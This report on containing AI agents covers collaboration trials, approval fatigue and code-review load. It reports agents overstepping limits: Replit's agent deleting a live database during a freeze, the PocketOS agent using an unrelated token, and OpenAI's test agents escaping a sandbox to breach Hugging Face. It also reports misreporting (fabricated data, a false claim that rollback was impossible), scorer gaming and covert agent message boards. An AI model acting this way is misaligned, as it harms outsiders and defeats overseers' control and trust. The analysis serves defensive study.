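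They also demonstrated a mixed team on a task that an agent had failed because it couldn't navigate the folders. A person collected the files, and the agent then did the analysis correctly. The agent finished 68.7% faster than a person working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found that mixed teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although they treat this result as exploratory.

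None of this requires a shared account. At Tidewell, a support worker could explain the old time-zone format through a form, and an engineer could copy the necessary files into the agent's zone. The trials provide evidence for combining human and AI work, but they rarely compare a shared system with a checked interface. Without that comparison, Tidewell can't use the trials to estimate how much useful work it would lose by separating people and agents.

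### A shared workspace with an AI partner

Ju and Aral (2025) ran the largest experiment with a truly shared workspace, reported in *Collaborating with AI Agents*. They randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with another person or with an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Partners could chat, edit the same text, choose pictures and generate new ones. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could do everything a person could except submit an advertisement. Participants had 40 minutes and were not told whether their partner was human.

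People with an agent produced 50% more advertisements per person. Judges rated the text of these advertisements 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and the pictures 0.14 points lower. The advertisements were also more alike. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where they got 4.9 million views. The two kinds of team did not differ significantly in click rates, cost per click or how long people read the report.

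The study's totals imply that a person with an agent produced about 5.8 advertisements and a pair of people about 7.6. The pair produced more but used twice as much human time, so the gain of 50% per person doesn't mean that an agent was worth more than a second person. Both people in a pair also had to confirm each submission, which may have slowed them down. The study had no group of people working alone, so Ju and Aral couldn't measure how much the agent added to one person's output.

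Participants paired with an agent sent 56% more messages, made 73% fewer direct edits and gave their partner a larger share of the writing than those in human pairs. Teams with an agent produced more and better work when their messages stuck to the task, whereas friendly conversation was associated with higher output in human pairs. An agent in Tidewell's chat system might therefore need clear requests more than access to everything colleagues say to each other.

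In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) ran 1,482 sessions in which software simulated the human members of research teams. Adding members could lower performance if the team had no way to coordinate. Performance improved when the team had a shared memory and a designated member had to approve certain actions. The researchers tested these two measures together, and simulated people may be more attentive than real ones. Still, besides any protection it provides, an approval step may help a team do its work by making clear who decides.

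### How much independence companies and developers give agents

Companies have often given their agents less independence than the products allow. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had systems in production or pilot use (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2026). Of the deployed agents, 68% took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate their work. Developers preferred fixed workflows and gave up some capability to keep agents reliable.

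Most of these results concern how companies build agents and what they want from them. 80% of respondents wanted higher productivity, while only 12% named reduced risk as a benefit. One safety finding is that several teams first released agents to their own employees, because mistakes there did less harm and people were available to supervise. This is a good argument for starting with staff, but it depends on what staff systems contain. At Tidewell, an agent for employees might have much more direct access to patient records than one that answers clinics' questions.

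The sample overrepresents the researchers' professional networks, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Agents have also changed a good deal since November 2025.

In a newer survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about both productivity and safety in August and September 2026. Half used coding agents every day. 53% gave their agents a high rating for independence in testing, and 34% did so for planning.

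The type of work explained only 2.1% of the variation in these ratings, while differences between developers explained 27.6%. If a company lets individuals decide how much freedom to give their agents, two engineers doing the same job may therefore choose quite different amounts. Tidewell would struggle to describe its own boundary unless it set some limits centrally.

Agents reduced the workload for 83% of respondents, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Wu and colleagues also asked what would persuade developers to give agents more freedom. In more than half of the answers, developers said they wanted limits on agents, visible actions or a way to undo mistakes. Containment could therefore lead people to delegate more work, though the survey didn't measure what developers did once they had these safeguards.

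### Why approval prompts provide weak protection

Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in May. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the rate had reached 97% by August 2026. Even the higher rate doesn't prove that users were careless in approving prompts.

Suppose a Tidewell agent makes 1,000 requests, and one of them is dangerous. An engineer who reads every request and judges it perfectly will approve 99.9% of them, and one who clicks "yes" without looking will approve 100%. The approval rates hardly differ, although only the first engineer stops the dangerous request. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

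Anthropic has also tested how often people refuse a dangerous request, using 1,053 paid testers. According to Willison, one permission prompt partway through each session was swapped for a clearly dangerous command, and the company running the test recorded whether the tester approved it. Hyrax, a software company, reports that testers stopped the command in 143 cases (13.6%). The model that screens commands in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

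Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but it can't be the whole explanation, because testers missed about 83% even early on. Some may not have understood the commands, and others may have trusted the agent from the start. Paid testers may also have less reason to be careful than engineers protecting their own employer's data. Anthropic published the test to support making automatic mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss for that reason.

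The result also affects how a company should read its approval records. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) suggests that if people repeatedly approve similar actions, the company may be able to automate them safely. That makes sense only if people considered the actions before approving them. Tidewell would do better to check whether the approved actions caused any harm, or to insert harmless test requests that an attentive person would refuse.

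Anthropic's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, so a session that would have produced 50 prompts now produces about 8, and the user is less tired when an important one appears. That alone would help only modestly, since even fresh testers missed most dangerous commands. The more important benefit is that the sandbox limits the commands run inside it even when nobody is paying attention. However, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

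Experienced users of Claude Code approve its actions automatically more often than new users, but they also interrupt it more. New users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder, and Anthropic found that experienced users did so roughly twice as often. In Anthropic's data, which the blog The Greek Courier (2026) reproduced, more experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

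These users may be watching the agent's general direction instead of approving each step. That can work well when an agent spends ten minutes rewriting the wrong part of a program, but it offers little protection when the agent uploads a patient list, because the upload may finish before anyone reacts. The higher rate of interruption might also have other causes, such as harder tasks. Anthropic's usage figures cover how people supervise, but not how many harmful actions either group prevented.

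The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests why careful engineers may still miss a dangerous action. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was not statistically significant, so how carefully developers reviewed code gave little indication of how they handled permission prompts. An agent can read a secret key or send data away without leaving any trace in the code the engineer later checks.

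Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave agents more independence also tended to examine requests less. However, developers who inspected line-by-line code changes were more careful with several risky types of action, including reading secrets and running destructive commands.

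All of these answers are self-reported. Wu and colleagues recruited people through social media and a survey platform, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after screening out careless, duplicate and automated responses. They also tested many pairs of answers, so the individual correlations are best treated as leads for further research. But the survey and Anthropic's test agree on the main point, that a person with the power to refuse may seldom use it when it matters.

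People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, while approving 97% of individual prompts. Plans may need correction more often than commands do, so this doesn't prove that users read them more carefully. Still, an engineer at Tidewell can better judge a plan to "change how the program reads old time zones" than the fortieth shell command needed to do it. The company could ask engineers to approve the plan and the release, and use the zone to limit what the agent does in between.

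### Reviewing code that agents write

When agents write more code, their human colleagues have more to review. Early trials had conflicting results on whether AI saves programmers time. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) cites field experiments in which 4,867 developers completed 26% more tasks with AI tools, and a trial in which 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with AI on their own projects. Those 16 developers had expected AI to make them at least 20% faster.

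*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged, and by April 2026 the company had roughly reached that target. After accounting for changes that affected everyone, the researchers attributed an increase of about 46% in pull requests per developer to AI tools.

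The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The table applies the study's percentages to a company that started with 100 pull requests a month.

| Pull requests per month | Before the target | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
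| Reviewed by an automated AI reviewer | 19 | 260 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more code in total, but the amount that no person had looked at grew about ninefold, and much of the additional human review consisted of approvals without comment. If Tidewell relied on an engineer to review every change, it could have the same problem, with engineers still following the rule but reviewing each change less thoroughly.

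He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. These measures only cover faults that someone noticed and corrected in the code. The study didn't measure security incidents or whether the code became harder to maintain, so it is good evidence about output but weak evidence about safety.

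Adopting AI was associated with 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, and the 12% increase wasn't statistically significant. A company with mostly old code may therefore get less extra output for the same amount of supervision. The company studied was also a favorable case, with no limits on spending for AI tools and strong support from management.

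Acceptance of AI-written pull requests depends on the setting. In earlier studies cited by He and colleagues, agent-written pull requests merged faster than others but were less likely to be accepted. At the company the team studied, pull requests labeled as AI-written merged at about the same rate as the rest, even though they were larger. They took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. Each had a developer as its author, so a colleague could explain the change, which isn't the case when an outside project receives a pull request from an unknown agent.

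### Agents acting under employees' names

The company's records marked AI-written code with the label "created-by-ai", and the share of pull requests with that label rose from almost none to about 90%. He and colleagues couldn't observe how the company attached the label. If developers sometimes forgot it, or used it for changes that AI had only helped with, the records would not show exactly which work an agent had done.

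Public code has a similar marker. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) identifies agent-written work on GitHub by a line in the description of a change that names Claude Code as a co-author. This works for research on many projects, but it is weak evidence in an investigation because a person can delete the line. The line also covers only changes that reach the repository. If Tidewell's agent repaired the reminders, the line could show that it had helped write the code, but not that it had first used an engineer's login to read forty patient records.

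Some systems deliberately run agents under people's own identities. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that lets scientists use AI agents to run large computations on shared computers. Each scientist gets a separate container, and every process in it, including the agents, runs under that scientist's identity. Jobs submitted by an agent carry the scientist's credential.

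This means the agent can't exceed the scientist's permissions, and the operators of the shared computers always know whose authority it used. But the name on the job doesn't show whether the scientist or the agent decided to submit it. The service collects usage data for each person but records the content of their work with the agents only if they consent. Without that content, an investigator might still be unable to tell a person's mistake from an agent's.

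Thareja and colleagues tested the service in case studies, including a reconstruction of a black hole image. The parts worked as designed, but the studies didn't measure how well investigators could use the records after a failure. The problem is more serious for an ordinary employee account, which usually gives access to email, files and several business systems, and which the employee and the agent may be using at the same time.

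Few developers seem to keep a separate record of what their agents do. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% reported logging or auditing agents' actions, although 53% restricted what agents could access. Even if Tidewell gave each agent its own account, it would still need to record which engineer assigned each task, so that a person remained responsible for the work.

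## Incidents where agents worked inside human systems

Few trials of people and agents working together recorded any damage, so most of the evidence on the harm shared access can do comes from incident reports. In four cases, the affected company or its founder has publicly described what happened. Coding agents deleted live data at two small businesses. Amazon's coding agent was involved in an outage that Amazon blames on a person. Thieves used an internal AI tool at Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in the course of stealing $6.3 billion.

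### A code freeze with nothing to enforce it

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneur community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent builds and runs apps from plain-language requests. He spent nine days having the agent build a front end, the part that users see, for a database of business contacts. The Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reproduces an article that says the app and the database both ran on Replit. The agent therefore had access to the live records while it was developing new code.

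Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). He had also declared a "code and action freeze", during which nothing was supposed to change. The agent still deleted the production database, which Fortune (2025) reports held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

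The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't undo the deletion, but The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that returns an app, including its database, to an earlier state. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back, according to the blogger Jack Vanlightly. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent had also fabricated test results and data.

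The freeze worked only if the agent obeyed it. If Replit had used a control outside the model to block changes to the database, the deletion would have failed whatever the agent did. A careless contractor with the same access could have deleted the same records, but software companies normally have contractors work on a test copy of the database. That practice is much older than AI agents and would have prevented this deletion.

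Replit's chief executive apologized. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, a post on a minor website, lists separate databases and safer rollback among the company's fixes. Rollback had already saved the data, because the deletion left the earlier saved state intact. Lemkin's experience is also a reason to check recovery options in the documentation or with the provider, rather than with the agent that caused the damage.

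### A token that could delete the backups

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026, the company had an agent working in its staging environment, a copy of the system where engineers try out changes before customers see them. The agent ran in Cursor, a programming tool, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It did so with an access token from a file unrelated to its task, according to Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026). PocketOS hadn't realized that the token allowed such deletions. The volume held the live database and its recent backups, and a single request to Railway deleted both. This took nine seconds, according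 to PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The crisis at PocketOS lasted about 30 hours after an AI coding agent deleted the startup's production database. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that PocketOS's customers had to reconstruct months of bookings by hand. The AI Incident Database reports that Railway later helped recover the data and patched its safeguards. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) says that Railway's chief executive helped restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion. If so, PocketOS may have spent most of the 30 hours trying to reach someone who could help.

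Crane blames failures at both Cursor and Railway. He also published what he calls the agent's written confession, which lists the safety rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can write a plausible but false explanation of its earlier actions. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds."* advises caution because some of the details come from the chatbot. Railway's record of the request would be better evidence of what happened, though it wouldn't explain why.

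PocketOS had separated its test environment from its live one, but the token worked in both. An engineer with that token could also have deleted the volume, but one whose login failed during a routine test would more likely have asked a colleague than searched unrelated files for another credential. Microsoft's Azure agent similarly arranged to get new tokens when its GitHub token expired. A company should therefore assume that an agent may use any credential it can read, whether or not anyone meant it to.

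In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then compound it by acting on it. At PocketOS, the agent wrongly chose to delete the volume to fix a login problem, and the token let it do so, with disastrous results. A narrower token would have prevented the deletion even if the agent had reasoned just as poorly.

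### Amazon's dispute over the Kiro outage

Amazon's case is less clear because the company disputes the reporting. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a live system in December 2025. Reuters reports that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. It affected Cost Explorer, a tool that customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, use to track their spending. According to The Decoder, the interruption was limited to one of the two AWS regions in mainland China.

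Amazon says user error caused the interruption, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It argues that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or with manual action. It also says the event didn't affect computing, storage or databases, and that no customers contacted it about the interruption. According to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, a spokesperson said Kiro asks for authorization before every action by default. However, the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected.

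These accounts are compatible on the main facts. Amazon called it a "coincidence" that AI tools were involved, so it disputes that the agent was responsible, not that it was involved. Amazon is probably right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but that doesn't show that a person would have done so as often. An engineer asked to make a limited change might have considered deleting everything and rejected the idea, or might have made the same mistake.

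Answering that question would require counting how often engineers and agents with similar permissions make destructive changes. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but outsiders can't check this without the counts. In Amazon's favor, its worst recent outage didn't involve an AI agent, judging by its public explanation. That outage, in October 2025, lasted 15 hours and took many companies' apps offline, including ChatGPT. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

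The Financial Times reported a second incident involving Amazon's AI tools. In *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, Amazon replies that "in both instances, this was user error" and that the second incident didn't affect a customer-facing service. Amazon's later statement calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the second incident affected only an internal system. Amazon's internal report might settle this, but the company never released it, and the newspaper relied on four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

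Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the ones customers use. This would help whether the agent or the engineer was at fault, because a second person could notice that a role is too broad before anyone uses it. Reviewing access also takes far fewer decisions than approving each command, so it should cause less approval fatigue. Kiro already had a similar rule. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* reports that Kiro normally needs two people to sign off on its changes, but in this case had its operator's permissions. If that is right, the operator's access let the agent get around the rule.

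### An internal AI tool in the hands of thieves

The thieves who attacked Binance spent about five months preparing. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the company's incident report. The attackers compromised an engineer's computer in June. Binance replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers had learned who his colleagues were. In September they used a fake job interview to compromise another engineer's computer.

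On 20 October, they used a compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to make the exchange's signing service, which authorizes transfers, send cryptocurrency to them. They emptied five wallets of 233.46 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes. The unauthorized withdrawals went on for nearly four hours, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026).

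The AI tool's ordinary job and exact permissions remain unclear. Anadolu Agency's *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı* (2026) reports that Binance is withholding some technical details so that other attackers can't use them, and that it has promised an independent review. The case shows that a company's own AI tool can help an intruder get from one employee's computer to others, but not how much the tool contributed. The thieves might have reached the same computers without it.

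Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers the use of the victim's AI the only new part of the attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he explains that the other steps, including the reuse of credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software, didn't need a model. His main advice to employees is to run unvetted code on a disposable virtual machine, never on a work computer. That would have protected the engineer's computer from the fake interview without a rule about AI.

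In its first statement, *Security Incident Update*, Binance said it had found no evidence that the wallets' private keys had leaked. The thieves could get the signing service to use the keys, so they didn't need to possess them. Microsoft's rule that an agent may use credentials but not possess them has the same weakness, because the service that holds the credentials still has to refuse harmful requests.

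By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, 45% of the total. Binance promised to cover customers' losses. It had suspended withdrawals as a precaution, and on 26 November, four weeks after the theft, it announced that they were working again (EconoTimes, *Binance Reopens Cryptocurrency Withdrawals After October Security Incident*, 2026).

Binance rebuilt systems and retired the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026). It later tightened access more generally. Co-chief executive Yi He said Binance had loosened some employee permissions during the year's push to adopt AI. *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company will now give workers only the information their jobs require. Binance is also setting up sandboxes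 for company devices and has invited three outside firms to audit its security.

Yi He's statement shows a risk of interleaving that productivity trials wouldn't detect. To make AI more useful, a company may relax its rules for people as well, and an intruder who takes over an employee's account then gets the wider access. The statement doesn't establish that the thieves used any of the loosened permissions.

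### Which boundary would have helped

Four ordinary safeguards might have prevented or limited the damage. The table gives a judgment on each, based on the public accounts.

| Case | Separate test and live data | Narrower credential | Backups out of reach | Second person's approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replit | Would have prevented the loss | Would have prevented the loss | Already existed and restored the data | Would probably have prevented the loss, if software enforced it |
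| PocketOS | Already existed, but the token worked in both environments | Would have prevented the loss | Would have shortened the disruption | Would probably have prevented the loss |
| Kiro | Unclear, because the task may have needed the live system | Would have prevented the outage | Little help, because the harm was lost time | Would probably have prevented the outage |
| Binance | Little help | Would probably have limited the theft | No help in recovering stolen money | Could have stopped unusually large transfers |

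A narrower credential is the only safeguard that would probably have helped in every case. In at least two cases, PocketOS and Kiro, the agent's access was also broader than somebody intended or knew. Predicting what an agent would need was hardly a problem in these cases. Neither a test task at PocketOS nor building a front end for Lemkin's contacts required permission to delete a live database.

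Backups help recover from accidents, even ones nobody foresaw. They have to be stored where the agent's credentials can't reach, which is the difference between Lemkin's quick recovery and PocketOS's 30-hour crisis. They don't help against a leak or a theft. Tidewell could restore deleted appointments from a backup, but that wouldn't make a leaked patient list secret again.

An action that takes nine seconds needs approval beforehand, but requiring approval for every withdrawal from a busy exchange would be impractical. Limiting how much money can leave in an hour, and requiring a person's approval for more, would interrupt less work. If the thieves took the money at a steady rate, they took about $26 million a minute, so even a limit that stopped them after half an hour would have saved most of it.

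Good practice for human engineers would have prevented the Replit and Kiro incidents if the companies had also applied it to agents. A separate test database would have protected Lemkin's records, and a correctly configured role would have kept Kiro from deleting the environment. Neither safeguard required an AI-only zone. The same practices would have prevented most of the Binance attack, although the company would also have had to treat its AI tool as a powerful account that an intruder might take over.

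The PocketOS incident is a better argument for a zone designed around agents. A company can usually leave a powerful token in an old file for years without harm, because no employee goes looking for it. An agent may find it in seconds while trying to finish an unrelated task. Telling the agent not to use other credentials would have the same weakness as Lemkin's freeze, so an environment with no live credentials is more reliable. A careful company might do this for its engineers too, but it is much more urgent for agents.

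Tidewell could combine these safeguards when the agent works on the late reminders. The agent would use invented patient records, including some in the old time-zone format, and its token would work only in the test environment. Tidewell would also keep a nightly copy of the live database in a separate account at another hosting company. If the agent deleted everything it could reach, Tidewell would lose only test data. If it also reached and deleted the live database, the clinics would lose at most a day of appointment changes.

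A narrower role stops the deletion whether a person or an agent attempts it, so whether a person would have made the same mistake matters less for these choices than Amazon's dispute suggests. It matters more when a company decides whether to pay for protection that applies only to agents, such as the separation that cost $15 a task in the earlier example. That protection is easier to justify if agents make more destructive mistakes than people with the same access, and the four cases can't establish whether they do.

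### Why published cases can't give a rate

People outside a company learn of only some of its failures. Lemkin and Crane posted about theirs on social media, and Crane's post got 4.5 million views, according to ChatAI. The Kiro outage became news because insiders spoke to a newspaper. Binance would have struggled to hide the loss of $6.3 billion. But if an agent deletes a table and an engineer restores it ten minutes later, the only record may be a few messages in the company's chat.

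Employees may also hide failures from their employers. Segal points out that someone who ran a suspicious file during a job interview would have to admit to looking for another job to report it. He has no information that this happened at Binance. He advises companies to promise in advance that they won't punish people for such reports, and to expect late and incomplete reports until they make that promise. Engineers who lent an agent their password against the rules would have a similar reason to stay quiet.

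Public incident databases don't remove this bias, because they depend largely on the same news coverage. The AI Incident Database entry on Kiro collects press articles and Amazon's reply. The OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, cites a news article's statements about AI to explain its classification. These databases are useful for finding cases and comparing accounts, but a rise in entries could reflect more failures, more agents or more interest from journalists.

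News coverage can make agents appear to cause more incidents than engineers when they cause fewer. Suppose that in one year engineers cause 1,000 serious deletions and agents cause 100. If journalists cover 1% of the engineers' deletions and 30% of the agents', because deletions by agents make better stories, the public reads about 10 by engineers and 30 by agents. The bias could also run the other way, since a company that sells agents has a reason to describe a failure as user error.

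Even a complete list of failures wouldn't be enough to calculate a failure rate. That also requires the number of tasks in which nothing went wrong, which newspapers have no reason to report. If agents with access to live systems caused 100 serious deletions in a million tasks, the rate would be 1 in 10,000, the rate at which separation clearly paid for itself at Tidewell. If the same 100 deletions occurred in a billion tasks, the rate would be 1 in 10 million, and shared access would be cheaper.

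Companies occasionally publish part of the missing information. Reuters' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) reports that Binance said it had detected and prevented 57 suspected threats linked to North Korea in 2026. But that figure depends on what Binance counts as a threat, and it doesn't measure how often employees used the AI tool without trouble. Tidewell could collect better figures about itself by logging every task in which an agent has live access, and counting both the requests its controls block and the failures they don't prevent.

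## Incidents where agents acted outside their test environments

Agents at Replit and PocketOS did damage because they had access to live systems. In 2026, agents attacked outsiders' systems while being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. Test environments are meant to prevent such harm by keeping agents away from anything real.

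Most of these agents were taking tests of hacking ability. In a common format, the capture-the-flag challenge, an agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. AI companies use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. To measure the most a model can do, they usually switch off the filters, called classifiers, that block hacking in their public products. Preventing harm then depends mostly on the test environment.

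In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to treating the incidents as one kind of failure. OpenAI's agents found a way out of a closed environment. Anthropic and Meta ran tests with an internet connection left open by accident, while AISI had opened one on purpose. OpenAI therefore needed a stronger barrier, Anthropic and Meta needed to check that theirs was closed, and AISI needed a better rule for when to open it.

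Martin thinks the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the agents. This is only partly true of OpenAI, whose monitoring tools raised two alerts before the worst of the damage.

### How OpenAI meant to isolate its agents

OpenAI published a technical report in August 2026 on how its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were taking ExploitGym, an 898-task test of whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses.

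Each run had its own container with a shell, a browser and other tools, and OpenAI controlled the container's network access separately. The agents needed software packages, the ready-made code that most programs depend on. OpenAI didn't want containers to download these from public sites, so it ran its own package server using JFrog's Artifactory. Some workloads could also read web pages through a second service, which applied central rules about what they could reach.

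This looks like the arrangement with checked interfaces. But the package server had two properties that undermined it.

The server could contact outside computers, which the containers could not do directly. An agent that found a flaw in the server could therefore use the server's network access, making it a confused deputy (a program tricked into misusing its privileges).

Second, many workloads shared a credential that let them store files on the server. An agent could leave a file there that an agent in another container would find, and neither had to break any technical rule.

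### Warning signs from May to July

The incidents began with tasks that agents had no legitimate way to complete. On May 8, during training, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on files on Google Drive when the agent had no internet access. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package server, failed, and left a file behind. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board.

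| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the package server. Around the same time, an internal team sees an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. |
| June 26 | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator rights on the server. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about scanning inside the research network. Staff trace it to ExploitGym, and the run continues. |
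| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity makes the server unavailable. Staff find the break-in, take the server offline and revoke the agents' credentials. |
| July 6 | OpenAI brings a rebuilt server online without the shared credential. |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resume. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |

The decision on June 27 is the hardest to defend. By then, staff knew that agents were using the package server both to exchange messages and to reach the rest of the network, but the on-call team advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents didn't understand how significant the message board was, even after the outage in July. It acknowledges that some early signs could have led to an earlier response.

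The weeks of delay also affected the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI trained it while the message board and the unintended internet access existed. In some training tasks, the model earned rewards after probing systems it was not supposed to use, and OpenAI later found that this probing became more common over one of the training runs. More serious kinds of unauthorized communication between agents, such as sharing data, also rose sharply. The effects of a leak in a training environment can therefore persist after it is fixed, because the model may have learned to look for others.

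### From the package server to Hugging Face

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% ran the internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and collaborative and did not plan to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its hacking filters off.

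Impossible tasks contributed here too. According to OpenAI, no model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents assigned these tasks looked for a way to make the automatic scorer mark them as solved anyway.

The two investigations differ somewhat on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes agents trying to find the answers online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already confident that their task had no proper solution. If they are right, removing the impossible tasks would have done more to prevent the attack than keeping the answers off the internet.

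On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed in a public dataset, and posted them to the message board. The next day, agents ran their first commands on one of Hugging Face's production servers. In under 13 hours, they went from one server process to administrative access across several clusters, which are groups of computers managed together. By July 13, they had run code on 41 of the platform's dataset workers, taken production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed a private repository and opened a draft request to merge new code, which was closed without being merged.

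OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. Most of the damage fell on Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. OpenAI hadn't put Hugging Face passwords in the containers, so an inventory of the zone would have shown nothing that could harm the company. The agents obtained the passwords after they got out. Once agents can use the open internet, they could damage any system whose credentials someone has carelessly published.

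### A late alarm and an imperfect record

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI had linked the attack to its own tests. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists OpenAI's ignorance of the attack among the main findings. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

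On July 19, OpenAI received an alert that agents had broken out of a container and were moving through its research systems. In a separate run that day, agents using a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator rights. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed on July 20 that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own incident. OpenAI disclosed the connection between its agents and that incident on July 21.

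OpenAI says its current monitoring, in which AI models examine agents' written reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is believable because the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI is judging in hindsight, and the monitor's designers knew what to look for. An alert also may not have been enough, since people who received one on June 27 let the test continue.

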